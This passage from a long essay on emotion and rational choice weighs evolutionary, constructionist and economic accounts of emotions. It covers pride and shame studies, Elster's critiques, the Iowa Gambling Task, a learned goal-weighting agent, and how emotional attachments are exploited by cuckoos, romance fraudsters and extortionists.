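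In a reply to the psychologist Agnes Moors, Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby argued that guilt and gratitude change stored magnitudes that many later decisions will use, rather than comparing actions. Moors had proposed that emotional behaviour comes from a general mechanism that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Sznycer and colleagues also denied that anyone has found a utility-maximising system that works across every area of life. Their theory therefore gives only qualified support to the idea that emotions are terms in a calculation. In their theory, anticipated shame is such a term, but guilt changes the weights, and there are many specialised calculations.

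### Pride in sixteen countries

Pride is the most direct test of whether a feeling measures anything. Suppose gathering brings in food worth 10 and hunting brings in food worth 8, but a successful hunter also earns admiration worth 4. Hunting is then the better choice, but a person has to predict the admiration to know that. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues argue in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* that anticipated pride is that prediction. If so, its strength should match how highly other people would think of the act.

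They recruited 1,458 people in 16 countries and analysed the answers of the 1,348 who had paid attention. Everyone read the same 25 short descriptions, such as being trustworthy, having many unique skills or being physically attractive. Some participants rated, from 1 to 7, how positively they would view someone else who fit each description. The rest rated how proud they would be if they fit it themselves. Within each country, the researchers compared the average pride for each description with the average valuation. The correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pride in one country also correlated with valuations in the other 15, with a mean correlation of 0.75. Two smaller studies in the United States and India brought the total to 2,085 participants.

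One of the smaller studies tested whether other pleasant emotions match valuations as well as pride does. Amusement and excitement matched them much less closely. Happiness did nearly as well as pride, with a correlation of 0.72 against 0.81 for pride in the United States, and 0.76 against 0.77 in India. In a statistical model that included all four emotions, pride still predicted valuation in both countries, but in India happiness predicted it about equally well. The other small study used descriptions that Americans and Indians value differently, and found that pride matched the local audience's valuations rather than the foreign audience's.

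These correlations are between averages for 25 descriptions, so they show that groups agree but are weak evidence of how well any one person's pride predicts her neighbours' opinions. Some national samples were small (Canada's had 29 people), and many participants were students or online workers. But Scrivner, Sznycer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Emotions Are Governed by a Common Grammar of Social Valuation*, report that the result replicated in ten small-scale societies. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the test with 81 students in Hawaii and an analysis plan registered in advance, and found a correlation of 0.90. For shame and disapproval, measured with 29 unflattering descriptions, they found 0.73. Sznycer had led the original studies but did not collect or analyse the new data.

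The shame studies covered acts ranging from missing a target in a throwing game to cheating on a spouse, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023) therefore asked whether shame would still track disapproval among acts that are about equally disgraceful. They concluded in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* that it does.

In *The emotion–valuation constellation* (2019), Sznycer and Aaron Lukaszewski extended the method to five emotions in the United States and India. One group rated how much they would value a person with each of 25 good qualities. Separate groups rated how strongly they would feel an emotion involving the same qualities: pride if they had the quality themselves, anger if a friend failed to acknowledge that they had it, gratitude if a friend convinced others that they had it, sadness if a neighbour who had it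 died, and guilt if they had secretly harmed someone who had it. All five emotions were stronger for the qualities that people valued more. Emotions as different as anger and sadness therefore seem to draw on the same valuations, as we would expect if the valuations are stored separately from the emotions that use them.

### Anger, strength and siblings

The theory also predicts, less obviously, that the same harm should make you angrier when the person who caused it gained less. Suppose a stranger pushes ahead of you at a public telephone and makes you miss your bus, so you lose an hour that you value at 50. If the call saves him 5,000, he would have pushed in even if he cared about you a good deal, so you learn almost nothing about his ratio. If the call saves him only 5, his ratio towards you must be below 0.1. Equity theory, which holds that people resent unequal outcomes, instead predicts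 more anger when he saves 5,000.

Aaron Sell and colleagues found the predicted pattern in five industrialised countries and among the Shuar of Ecuador. Righi and Silva Júnior repeated the study with 225 Brazilians. On a scale from −3 to +3, anger fell by 0.86 among those who learned that the call had saved the stranger 5,000 reais and by 0.04 among those who learned it had saved him 5, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. In another story, a classmate hid a cockroach in the participant's lunch. Anger rose by 1.67 if he had known whose lunch it was and hardly changed if he hadn't, a difference of 1.37 standard deviations.

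If anger is a bargaining tool, people with more power to do harm should use it more readily. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides reported in 2009 that men with greater upper-body strength angered more easily, felt entitled to better treatment and more often got their way in conflicts. The link fits the theory, but it doesn't require an evolved program that monitors strength, because a strong boy who wins his fights could learn that anger gets him what he wants.

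Learning is a less convincing explanation of the findings on siblings. Evolutionary theory implies that people should help their siblings and avoid sex with them. People can't directly detect who shares their genes, so Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides looked for cues that would have identified siblings among hunter-gatherers. An older child can see her mother caring for a new baby. A younger child, who wasn't born in time to see this, can go by how many years the two live in the same household. Both cues predicted how willing people were to help a sibling and how disgusted they were at the thought of sex with one. Familiarity might explain the helping, but it doesn't usually cause disgust.

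The cues had these effects even among people who knew they were not genetically related. Their feelings followed the cues rather than what they knew, as with the owner who knows that her dog will do nothing for her descendants.

### Shared concepts or evolved programs

Most of this evidence comes from people reading short descriptions and choosing numbers. Cohen and colleagues point out that few of their students had ever won a marathon or suffered a disfiguring accident. When rating how proud or ashamed they would be, the students may have imagined how they would see someone else in that position, which was the other group's task. The correlation would then show only that people agree about what is admirable. The anger stories face a similar objection, since anyone who understands excuses knows that "it was an emergency" is a better one than "I felt like it".

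The shame ratings from Hawaii partly answer this. Participants barely thought less of a person whose face had been disfigured in an accident (1.59 out of 7), but they rated their own shame in that situation at 5.14. For being ungenerous, the two ratings were 5.03 and 5.40. If people had rated their shame by taking the audience's point of view, they would have reported very little shame about the disfigurement. But the same ratings fit poorly with the claim that shame closely tracks disapproval. Perhaps people look down on disfigured people more than they admit on a questionnaire, which researchers could check by watching whom they choose to help.

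Ancient laws provide evidence beyond questionnaires. Sznycer and Carlton Patrick showed Americans and Indians offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code of about 1770 BCE, and from China's Tang Code, but not the penalties. Scrivner and colleagues report that participants gave higher ratings of wrongness, and of the shame an offender would feel, to offences that the codes punished more severely. This agreement across times and cultures suggests that people share some values, though it doesn't show that shame is a program for defending one's reputation.

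Constructionists reject the idea of emotion programs. Van Berkum (2023) lists psychological construction as one of four currently influential views of emotion. Its best-known advocate, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, argues that people have no inborn circuit for fear or anger. On her account, the brain interprets sensations from the body using concepts it has learned, and a person feels fear when the brain applies the concept of fear. Constructionists point out that facial expressions, bodily changes and behaviour vary a great deal between episodes that go by the same name. They can also accept the pride results, since people in any society need to learn what their neighbours admire.

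Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby agree about much of this variation but conclude that the underlying emotion programs should be universal, much as people everywhere have the same machinery for seeing colour. The fear of a predator and the fear of losing a friend may be separate programs that share a word. Facial expressions give information away, so selection should have made people show them only when that helped. They would therefore expect someone who has done something disgraceful in private and hears footsteps not to look ashamed. Behaviour should vary too, because a program that takes account of strength, escape routes and allies will lead to flight in one case and a fight in another.

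These replies show that variation doesn't refute the theory, but they also make the theory harder to test. If no word, face, feeling or action identifies an emotion, researchers can identify one only by working out what its program should do and checking whether that happens. They could also explain away a failed prediction by proposing another program. Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby try to limit this by counting two kinds of fear as distinct only if they set attention, memory, goals and physiology differently.

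The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth take a position between the two. They accept that natural selection shaped the emotions, but because selection modifies older states instead of designing new ones, they expect emotions to overlap, have blurred boundaries and serve several functions each. Tooby and Cosmides, by contrast, see no reason to expect emotions to be less well engineered than the eye. If Nesse and Ellsworth are right, the strength of a feeling is a rough measure of several things at once. The Indian results for pride and happiness seem to fit their view better.

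Further questionnaires are unlikely to settle the matter. For *How pride works*, researchers asked Americans and Indians how proud each of 25 achievements would make them, and how much they would want to tell others, demand better treatment, invest in the trait and take on new challenges. A pride program should make all of these rise together, but respondents' concept of pride could produce the same pattern, since anyone who has the concept knows that proud people boast. A better test would use a cause that isn't part of the concept. In 2017, Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby listed some then untested predictions of this kind, such as that physically strong people and people who can easily find new friends should be less prone to shame.

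The sibling findings already come close to such a test, because the participants' concept of a relative conflicted with their childhood cues. Comparable results for shame or anger, based on recorded behaviour rather than ratings, would be hard for a constructionist to explain. If the responses occurred together only in societies that have a word for the emotion, that would support Barrett's account. Nesse and Ellsworth would expect them to occur together in every society, but loosely, with no clear boundaries between emotions.

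## The case that emotions change or replace the calculation

Evolutionary psychologists accept that guilt or fear can change the weights and probabilities a person uses to make decisions, and they defend these changes as good bets for our ancestors. Many economists have used a simpler model, in which an emotion is one more thing to gain or avoid. Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, objected that this covers only half of what emotions do. Guilt makes theft less attractive, but a strong emotion may also make a person worse at weighing theft against other options.

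### Guilt, haste and regret

In the simple model, guilt works like a fine. If stealing a library book would bring a student a benefit of 20 and guilt of 30, she leaves it on the shelf. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel, 2025) uses a model of this kind to advise lawmakers. The prospect of guilt or shame deters some people from breaking the law, so the state can spend less on enforcement.

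Elster's counterexample is a pill that erases guilt. If the pill costs 5, the student should take it and steal the book, for a net gain of 15. Elster thinks that anyone whom guilt could deter would refuse, because she would feel just as guilty about taking the pill. An economist could count that guilt as a second fine, but then we can imagine a pill that erases it as well, and she would refuse that pill too. She would feel guilty because she objects to stealing. We can still write this as a calculation by giving the theft itself a utility of −30, however she would feel afterwards, but then the guilt is no longer what deters her.

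People do have one way of escaping guilt that resembles the pill. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster describes how those who have harmed someone come to believe that the victim deserved it. This supports the idea that guilt is a burden people want to shed. But the escape works only if they don't notice what they are doing, and it leaves them with a false belief that may affect how they treat the victim later.

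Strong emotions also make people hurry. Elster distinguishes impatience, a preference for early rewards, from urgency, a preference for acting early. An impatient person takes a reward of 3 soon over a reward of 5 later. Someone who feels urgency acts now for a reward of 3 when she could act later for a reward of 4, even though both rewards would arrive on the same day. Economists model impatience by discounting later rewards. Discounting can't produce urgency, because rewards that arrive on the same day are discounted equally, so 4 is still worth more than 3. The formula would also need a term for the discomfort of waiting, which would drop to zero when the emotion passed.

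Urgency mainly harms people's beliefs. The dog's owner may panic and decide tonight, when a scan tomorrow would have told her much more about the odds. Her belief is poor because she stopped gathering evidence, even if neither hope nor fear has biased it. Elster grants that haste is right when waiting is dangerous, as when the shape on the path could be a snake.

Most emotions fade, and people feeling them often fail to foresee this. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the number of young American men who expressed an interest in joining the army rose by half, but enlistment hardly changed. Elster suggests that the feeling wore off during the months it takes to enlist. But telling a pollster that one is interested requires much less commitment than joining, so the figures don't establish that fading emotion explains the gap.

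Even an expected emotion can cause trouble for the formula. Regret depends on what a person would have got by choosing differently, so it makes the value of an option depend on the alternatives. Rick and Loewenstein give an example with three gambles and three equally likely states of the world:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Gamble B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
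| Gamble C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose regret grows with the square of the amount missed. Someone who picks A over B could miss out on $10 in two of the states, for a total regret of 100 + 100 = 200. If she picks B, she could miss out on $20 in one state, for a regret of 400. She therefore prefers A to B, and by the same reasoning she prefers B to C and C to A. Giving each gamble a single score cannot produce this cycle of preferences, and a trader could exploit the cycle to take her money.

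The evidence that people behave this way is modest. Rick and Loewenstein report that regret seems to affect choices only when the possibility of regret is conspicuous. People may pick the worse of two lotteries when the layout draws their attention to a prize they could miss, but pick the better one when only the layout changes.

### Choices that people fail to foresee

Loewenstein's experiments concern feelings strong enough to make people act in ways they would not have predicted. *The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Decision Making* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports an experiment in which 35 male students in California answered questions on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Unaroused men averaged 88 and aroused men 69 when asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they didn't know. Unaroused men averaged 20 and aroused men 45 when asked whether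 they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no.

The questions were about moments when a man would be aroused anyway, so if the men had understood how arousal affects them, both groups would have given the same answers. The gap suggests that calm men don't foresee what they will want when aroused, and that they may make plans they won't keep.

Later studies found similar effects, though *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with 91 men and women, found a smaller one. Crosby (2021) cites other studies in which arousal made people less inclined to use condoms, and two in which it led to riskier play at blackjack, though in one of those two the effect was clear only in men.

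Arousal has much less influence on decisions that have nothing to do with sex. *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (2016) reports that arousing pictures had a negligible effect on people's patience, choice of snack and willingness to risk losses, although people took slightly more risks for gains. Imhoff and Schmidt tested whether arousal weakens restraint in general, and reported that the effect was specific to sexual behaviour in both men and women. A strong feeling seems to change how people treat the object of that feeling more than it disturbs their reasoning in general.

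Sometimes, though, a feeling leads to an answer that makes no sense, no matter what the person wants. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study in which people said they would pay slightly more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy pays out whenever the first does, so it is worth at least as much to anyone who values a payout. People probably offered more for the first because the word "terrorism" frightened them.

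All these feelings concern the decision itself. Findings about moods unrelated to the decision have replicated poorly. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three experiments in which unrelated disgust had made people behave less ethically, and found no effect across 1,239 participants. In another well-known experiment, 40 students were more likely to share a news article if they were physically worked up, but two repeats with 111 and 160 people did not find this effect. The finding that sad people will pay more for things did replicate in a new setting. The old and new results combined show a small to medium effect of about 0.43 standard deviations.

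The claim that strong feelings make people neglect probability is also in some doubt. Rottenstreich and Hsee's finding about electric shocks came from a paper that also reported a preference for emotionally attractive prizes when the prize was uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that the large Many Labs 2 project tried to repeat the second result and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment. Still, the effects of intense feelings about the choice itself are stronger evidence against the calculation than the effects of sunshine or a bad smell.

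### Deliberating without feeling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued nearly the opposite, that people decide badly when they feel too little. His patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They kept their intelligence but made ruinous choices about money and work. One spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment.

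Good and bad outcomes cause reactions in the body. In Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, a trace of the reaction returns when a person later considers a similar option. The trace marks the option as promising or dangerous, so she doesn't have to work through every consequence. A patient whose brain damage prevents the trace from returning has to decide by reasoning alone.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players turn over cards from four decks and try to win as much as they can, without being told each deck's payouts or penalties. In two decks, every card pays $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. In the other two, every card pays $50 and the penalties add up to $250 in every ten cards, for a net gain of $250.

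Ten healthy people and six patients played the version that Bechara and colleagues published in 1997. According to Rick and Loewenstein, both groups backed away from the $100 decks after a heavy loss, but the patients went back to them sooner and often went bankrupt. The researchers also measured sweating. Healthy players began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck, when they couldn't yet say which decks were bad. The patients never sweated in anticipation, and some of them kept choosing the bad decks even after they eventually worked out which ones they were.

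Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first of these findings in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players only broad questions about what they knew. Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions at regular intervals and found that players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. Conscious knowledge could therefore have guided them without an earlier bodily signal. The sweating might just show that they expected a risky card.

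In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation for the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose badly. In the original game, the first few cards from the $100 decks bring only wins, so players learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may lie in changing a learned value rather than in lacking fear. Later work raised doubts about the task itself, because many healthy players favour a losing deck with large but rare penalties.

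The patients' difficulties are real, and the damaged region clearly helps people learn and update what options are worth. Researchers still dispute whether signals from the body play this role, and the card game is no longer good evidence that these signals guide people before they know which choices are better.

Feelings may also matter because reasoning often fails to settle on one option, as with the man choosing between two appointment dates. Elster asks whether emotions can help in such cases, and *Decision making in Economics* (2020) traces the suggestion to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. If both dates score the same, the formula doesn't favour either. Yet a calculation that counted time spent deliberating as a loss would have favoured tossing a coin after a minute. Feelings may be what usually stops people from deliberating for too long, but a simple rule would also work.

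### Threats that are worth making but not worth carrying out

The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that an emotion can benefit the person who feels it because it overrides calculation. Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing goods worth 200. The owner could track him down afterwards, which would cost her 300 in time and lost earnings and cost him 400, but she would not get the goods back.

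| | Thief | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, and the owner lets it go | +200 | −200 |
| Theft, and the owner retaliates | −200 | −500 |

An owner who calculates will let a theft of 200 go, because pursuing the thief would cost her another 300. The thief can work this out, so he steals. If he knows she has a temper and would pursue him whatever the cost, he stays away, and she keeps her goods without spending the 300. Her anger helps her only if it deters him, because once he has stolen from her, it makes her worse off.

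A temper is therefore a disadvantage if thieves often ignore it. If a share f of them steal anyway, because they are drunk or desperate, the hot-tempered owner loses 500 × f on average. The calculating owner, whom every thief robs, loses 200. The temper leaves its owner better off only if f is below 0.4.

The thief also has to be able to recognise a real temper. He breaks even when the chance of retaliation is one half, since 200 − 0.5 × 400 = 0. Suppose that 20 owners in every 100 have a temper and the other 80 pretend to. If a quarter of the pretenders are convincing, 20 of the 40 owners who seem to have a temper really do, and the thief breaks even by stealing from them. If half the pretenders are convincing, only 20 of 60 do, so the chance of retaliation falls to one in three and he gains about 67 on average by stealing. Owners with real tempers then lose 500 each time, while pretenders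 lose 200, so selection would work against the temper.

Frank thought that real emotions are hard to fake because people have little control over blushing and some facial muscles. Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, replies that actors and con artists can reliably produce emotions, including bodily arousal, and need less imagination to do so as they practise. Whether the signal still works depends on how many people can do this. In the example, it works as long as fewer than a quarter of pretenders succeed.

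Some evidence suggests that strangers can judge each other's intentions moderately well. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, people talked for half an hour, then chose in private whether to cooperate with or cheat each other in a game for money. About 26% cheated overall, compared with 57% of those whose partners had expected them to cheat. But the conversation let them make promises, and the game tested honesty rather than vengeance.

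Other experiments show that people retaliate at a loss. *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms* (Elster, 2005) discusses several, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Someone who refuses 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to punish a mean offer. People will pay to punish even partners they won't meet again, so they are not simply trying to get better treatment from the same person later. These results fit the idea that people have a vengeful disposition, but they don't show whether others can detect it, because players in such experiments usually can't see each other.

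A reputation for retaliating could also deter theft, as a visible emotion does. In a village where everyone hears about each theft, a calculating owner would spend 300 on retaliation once if it prevented two later thefts of 200. Hirshleifer and Frank's argument adds something only where people can't build a reputation, or where they expect no further dealings after an injury. For most of human history people lived in small groups whose members remembered past conduct for a long time, so reputation, the simpler explanation, is hard to rule out.

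Guilt might work as a promise the way anger works as a threat, because a person who would feel terrible about cheating is safer to do business with. *Guilt*, a blog post on the rationalist site LessWrong, notes that people announce their guilt to others and that courts may give remorseful offenders shorter sentences. A court that does this rewards a convincing display of remorse, whether or not the offender feels it.

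Rage can also weaken the threat of revenge. Elster observes that people who take revenge at once, without considering the risks, are the most likely to botch it, while those calm enough to plan may no longer want it. If the angry owner hurts the thief only half the time, the thief's expected loss from retaliation falls from 400 to 200, and he no longer loses by stealing, on average.

### Weights that change with the situation

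We can describe the angry owner without saying that she has stopped calculating. If revenge is worth more than 300 to her while she is angry, retaliation is the option with the highest score. The same move works for hunger, fear and arousal. Let the weight on each goal depend on the state s that a person is in:

score of a in s = w₁(s) × Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s) × Q₂(s, a) + …

Each Q is how well the act a serves one goal, and each w is how much that goal counts at the moment.

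Ainslie argues that something like this must be true, because any behaviour has to compete with whatever might replace it, and competition requires a common currency. Ainslie thinks people even choose their emotions for the reward they bring. A driver who has been cut off may try out the thought of getting angry before settling into it, and people pay to be frightened on roller coasters. Ainslie also cites an experiment in which training with rewards reversed a conditioned rise in heart rate before a shock, a response that psychologists had classed as automatic.

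*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) proposes that every emotion reflects one quantity from machine learning, the change in how good a learner's prospects look:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the learner expected from its old situation, V(s′) is the value it expects from the new one, and γ discounts the future. If the dog's owner valued her prospects at 4,000 and then learns the dog has died, δ is −4,000. A single number can represent how bad the news is but can't by itself explain why she grieves instead of getting angry.

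In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns its own changing weights. They drew on Agnes Moors's theory, which treats emotional behaviour as the pursuit of highly valued goals. The agent moves around a nine-square grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy and uses one with each action. Batteries refill its energy, and fruit earns it points for achievement. The game ends if the agent asks for help or runs out of energy, and running out also brings a penalty.

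Training has two stages. First, an inner controller learns to act under any fixed pair of weights on achievement and energy, and the researchers freeze it. Then an outer network learns which weights to send to the controller in each situation. The outer network's only reward is 1 for every step the agent survives, and nobody programs it to favour batteries when energy is low. In one game, it put nearly all the weight on energy for about five steps, switched to achievement once the agent had taken a battery, and switched back as energy ran down.

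Liu and colleagues compared this agent with several others over 200,000 games:

| How the agent sets its priorities | Steps survived | Fruit collected | Games in which it asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| Handwritten rule based on batteries left | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Handwritten rule based on energy | 11.81 | 1.47 | 90% |
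| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |

Changing the weights clearly works better than keeping them fixed, but the learned weights beat the better handwritten rule by less than half a step. The agent trained directly to survive does best, and comes close to the longest possible life with two batteries, which is 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 steps. The outer network falls short because it can only choose among behaviours that the inner controller has already learned. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap would close if those behaviours included the best action in every situation.

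The agent's shift to achievement seems to be a way of surviving longer, not a sign that its survival is secure. In 93.3% of the situations where nearly all the weight was on achievement, no batteries were left, so the agent could extend its life only by not ending the game early. When the weight is on energy, the inner controller tends to ask for help once the batteries are gone. Putting the weight on achievement probably keeps the agent going by sending it after fruit instead. The network's reward takes no account of fruit, so the weight doesn't show that fruit is part of the network's goal.

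A second, larger environment added danger and a third goal, safety. The agent with learned weights put most of its weight on energy, safety or achievement, depending on the situation. It survived 14.81 steps, against 16.26 for the agent trained directly. Both worlds are tiny and artificial. The network also has no memory, so it can't reproduce anger that outlasts its cause, and its priorities may persist only because the situation does. Liu and colleagues say that the weights are not feelings and don't correspond to fear or happiness. Their model shows that shifting priorities can serve a fixed goal, but it doesn't capture the haste that leaves people with poor beliefs or the owner's refusal to put a price on her dog.

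### Explaining a choice or redescribing it

If the weights can take any value in any situation, the wider formula can fit almost anything. Suppose the dog's owner accepts the surgery when she is calm and declines it when she is anxious. We can say that money counted 1.5 times as much when she was anxious, but we chose that number to match what she did. *Quantification of emotions in decision making* (2022) criticizes many rivals to expected utility for this, because they were designed to explain one or a few known findings and have several parameters that must be fitted to the data.

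The weight explains her choice when it also predicts her other choices. If anxiety makes every unit of money count 1.5 times, then on the same afternoon she should also turn down a coat that is worth 120 to her and costs 100, since 120 − 150 = −30. If instead she declined the surgery because fear lowered her estimate of its chances of success, she should buy the coat. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their own setting because their weights come from the survival reward, not from the behaviour the weights are meant to explain. Nobody has an equivalent source of weights for people, so researchers mostly infer them from the choices themselves.

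Ainslie's account faces the same difficulty. If people panic or grieve because of a hidden reward, we need some way to detect the reward other than the panic or grief itself. The experiment on heart rate is a start, since it changed a response by changing its consequences.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the wider formula, whatever weights we choose. No weights on money and safety can explain why people valued insurance against terrorism more than insurance against everything, which includes terrorism. To fit that result, we would have to let the policy's wording change the probabilities, and the calculation would then contain the error it was supposed to explain away.

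Elster gives a case where a calculation and a cruder process would lead to different behaviour. Some economists argue that workers believe their job is safe when the comfort of believing it outweighs the expected loss from being wrong. Elster doubts that the unconscious mind can make such trade-offs between present and future, and proposes that people look first at what is at stake. If the stakes are low, they believe what they like without checking the evidence. Suppose the comfort is worth 3 and an accident would mean a loss of 10. At a 10% chance of an accident, the expected loss is 1, and workers would hold the comforting belief under both theories. At 90%, the expected loss is 9, so a worker who calculates would give the belief up, while one who follows Elster's process would keep it as long as a loss of 10 seemed too small to worry about.

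## How emotional attachments can be exploited

Elster's workers harm themselves by believing what is comfortable. Emotions also let other people profit at our expense, and critics of the evolutionary view use this to argue that the strength of a feeling doesn't show that anything valuable is at stake. Emotions respond to cues, which can occur without the situation they used to signal and which someone can supply on purpose. The emotion then serves ends unrelated to its evolved function.

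The premises are hard to deny, since the evolutionary models themselves rely on cues. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the exploitation works. An exploiter can forge a cue, exaggerate one, threaten something the victim really loves, or take advantage of changes in her feelings.

### Forged cues

The common cuckoo lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest, and the warblers then bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood of their own. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, found that the chick's size alone does not explain this. When they put a lone blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in the nest, the warblers fed it only about as often as they would feed one warbler chick.

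The cuckoo chick's begging call gets it more food. A single warbler chick calls about once every three seconds and a brood about 3.6 times a second, while a lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times a second. When a loudspeaker next to the blackbird or thrush chick played the calls of a cuckoo or of a warbler brood, the warblers fed the chick as often as they would feed a cuckoo. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, Rebecca Kilner recalls wondering whether cuckoos had some special trick, and finding that "they just tap into the existing rules" between chicks and parents. Another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, has bare patches on its wings that look like the open mouths of extra chicks.

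Romance fraudsters feign love to build a relationship online over weeks or months, then ask for money for an emergency, an investment or a trip to meet. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* gives 10,784 UK reports in the same year, with an average loss of £9,500. UK reports rose by 29% from 2024, though police think greater awareness may explain part of the rise. Neither country's total includes unreported cases.

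Suppose a woman sends 9,500 for an operation that she believes will save a man she met online. His recovery would be worth 20,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that his story is true. She therefore expects a net value of 0.9 × 20,000 − 9,500 = 8,500. The real chance is zero, so she loses 9,500. Her mistake is in the probability, while the value she puts on the life of someone she loves could be reasonable. A dealer in fake paintings could cheat an unemotional investor in the same way.

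The victim's affection may still have contributed to her mistake. Tooby and Cosmides expect jealousy to lower the amount of evidence a person needs to believe something, and love might likewise make her quicker to believe a story about a hospital. Police warn people about anyone who expresses strong emotions very early, which suggests that such declarations affect judgement. This kind of deception can therefore support the claim that emotions distort beliefs, but it doesn't show that the victim values the wrong things.

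It is less clear that the warbler has a false belief, since it may only have a rule for how much food to bring when it hears certain calls. If we tell the woman the truth and she stops paying, she was mistaken about the facts, but we cannot run this test on a warbler.

### Exaggerated cues

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at a parent's bill to get food. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that the chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a real bill. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of a jellyfish's lures, describes a related experiment in which adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube rather than an egg. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for.

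Selection can correct an animal's response to something only if its ancestors encountered that thing. Suppose a bird's eggs are between 60 and 80 millimetres long, and the larger ones produce stronger chicks. A preference for larger eggs works well over that range. If no ancestor encountered an egg 200 millimetres long, none lost descendants by preferring one, so selection has set no upper limit on the size the bird prefers.

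Biologists often mistook the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth for a supernormal stimulus. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of nestlings in robin, dunnock and reed warbler nests. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than their nestmates.

People respond to exaggerated cues too, though the evidence is mostly informal. The psychologist Stewart-Williams suggests that online videos of baby animals are popular because they trigger psychological mechanisms that evolved for dealing with other people. Viewers don't believe the animals are their children, so correcting their beliefs wouldn't change their response.

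Supernormal stimuli are therefore another reason not to assume that something contributes much to fitness because it provokes a strong feeling, since the bird on the cube will hatch nothing. But they don't show that the person watching kittens has made a mistake by her own standards. If she enjoys the hour and would choose it again, she got what she wanted. If she meant to go to bed and regrets it every night, her preferences conflict, but the evidence for that is her regret, not the fact that kittens are a supernormal stimulus.

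### Leverage over something the victim loves

Suppose a thief takes the owner's old dog and demands 4,000 for its return. The dog is worth 5,000 to her, so she pays if she trusts him to return it. She ends up 1,000 better off than if she had refused, but 4,000 worse off than before the theft. The theft is profitable only because she is attached to the dog.

Yet she has no false beliefs, and her preferences are consistent. Leverage works on anything people value, whether or not emotion is involved. The FBI also received more than 3,600 complaints in 2025 about ransomware, software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. A company may pay to recover its accounts without being emotionally attached to them.

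The last step of the critics' argument fails in this case. The strength of the owner's feeling does show that something valuable to her is at stake, but the thief is relying on that feeling to make her pay. She would be safer if thieves knew she would never pay, just as being known for a temper can protect a person. But if a thief took the dog anyway, she would lose it by refusing to pay.

Criminals also exploit shame. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of their victims. If Sznycer and colleagues are right that shame anticipates a loss of other people's regard, the victims' shame may be accurate, because the criminal threatens exactly that loss. But the FBI adds that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from asking for help, so even accurate shame can make them easier to exploit. Many of these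 crimes also begin with a forged cue, when the criminal pretends to be someone of the victim's own age who wants a relationship.

### Selling and buying back

Suppose a woman owns her grandmother's watch. On a calm day she sells it for 400. A week later she misses it so badly that she pays 700 to get it back. She is now 300 poorer, and if she does this ten times she will have lost 3,000. Philosophers and economists call a person who can be exploited this way a money pump.

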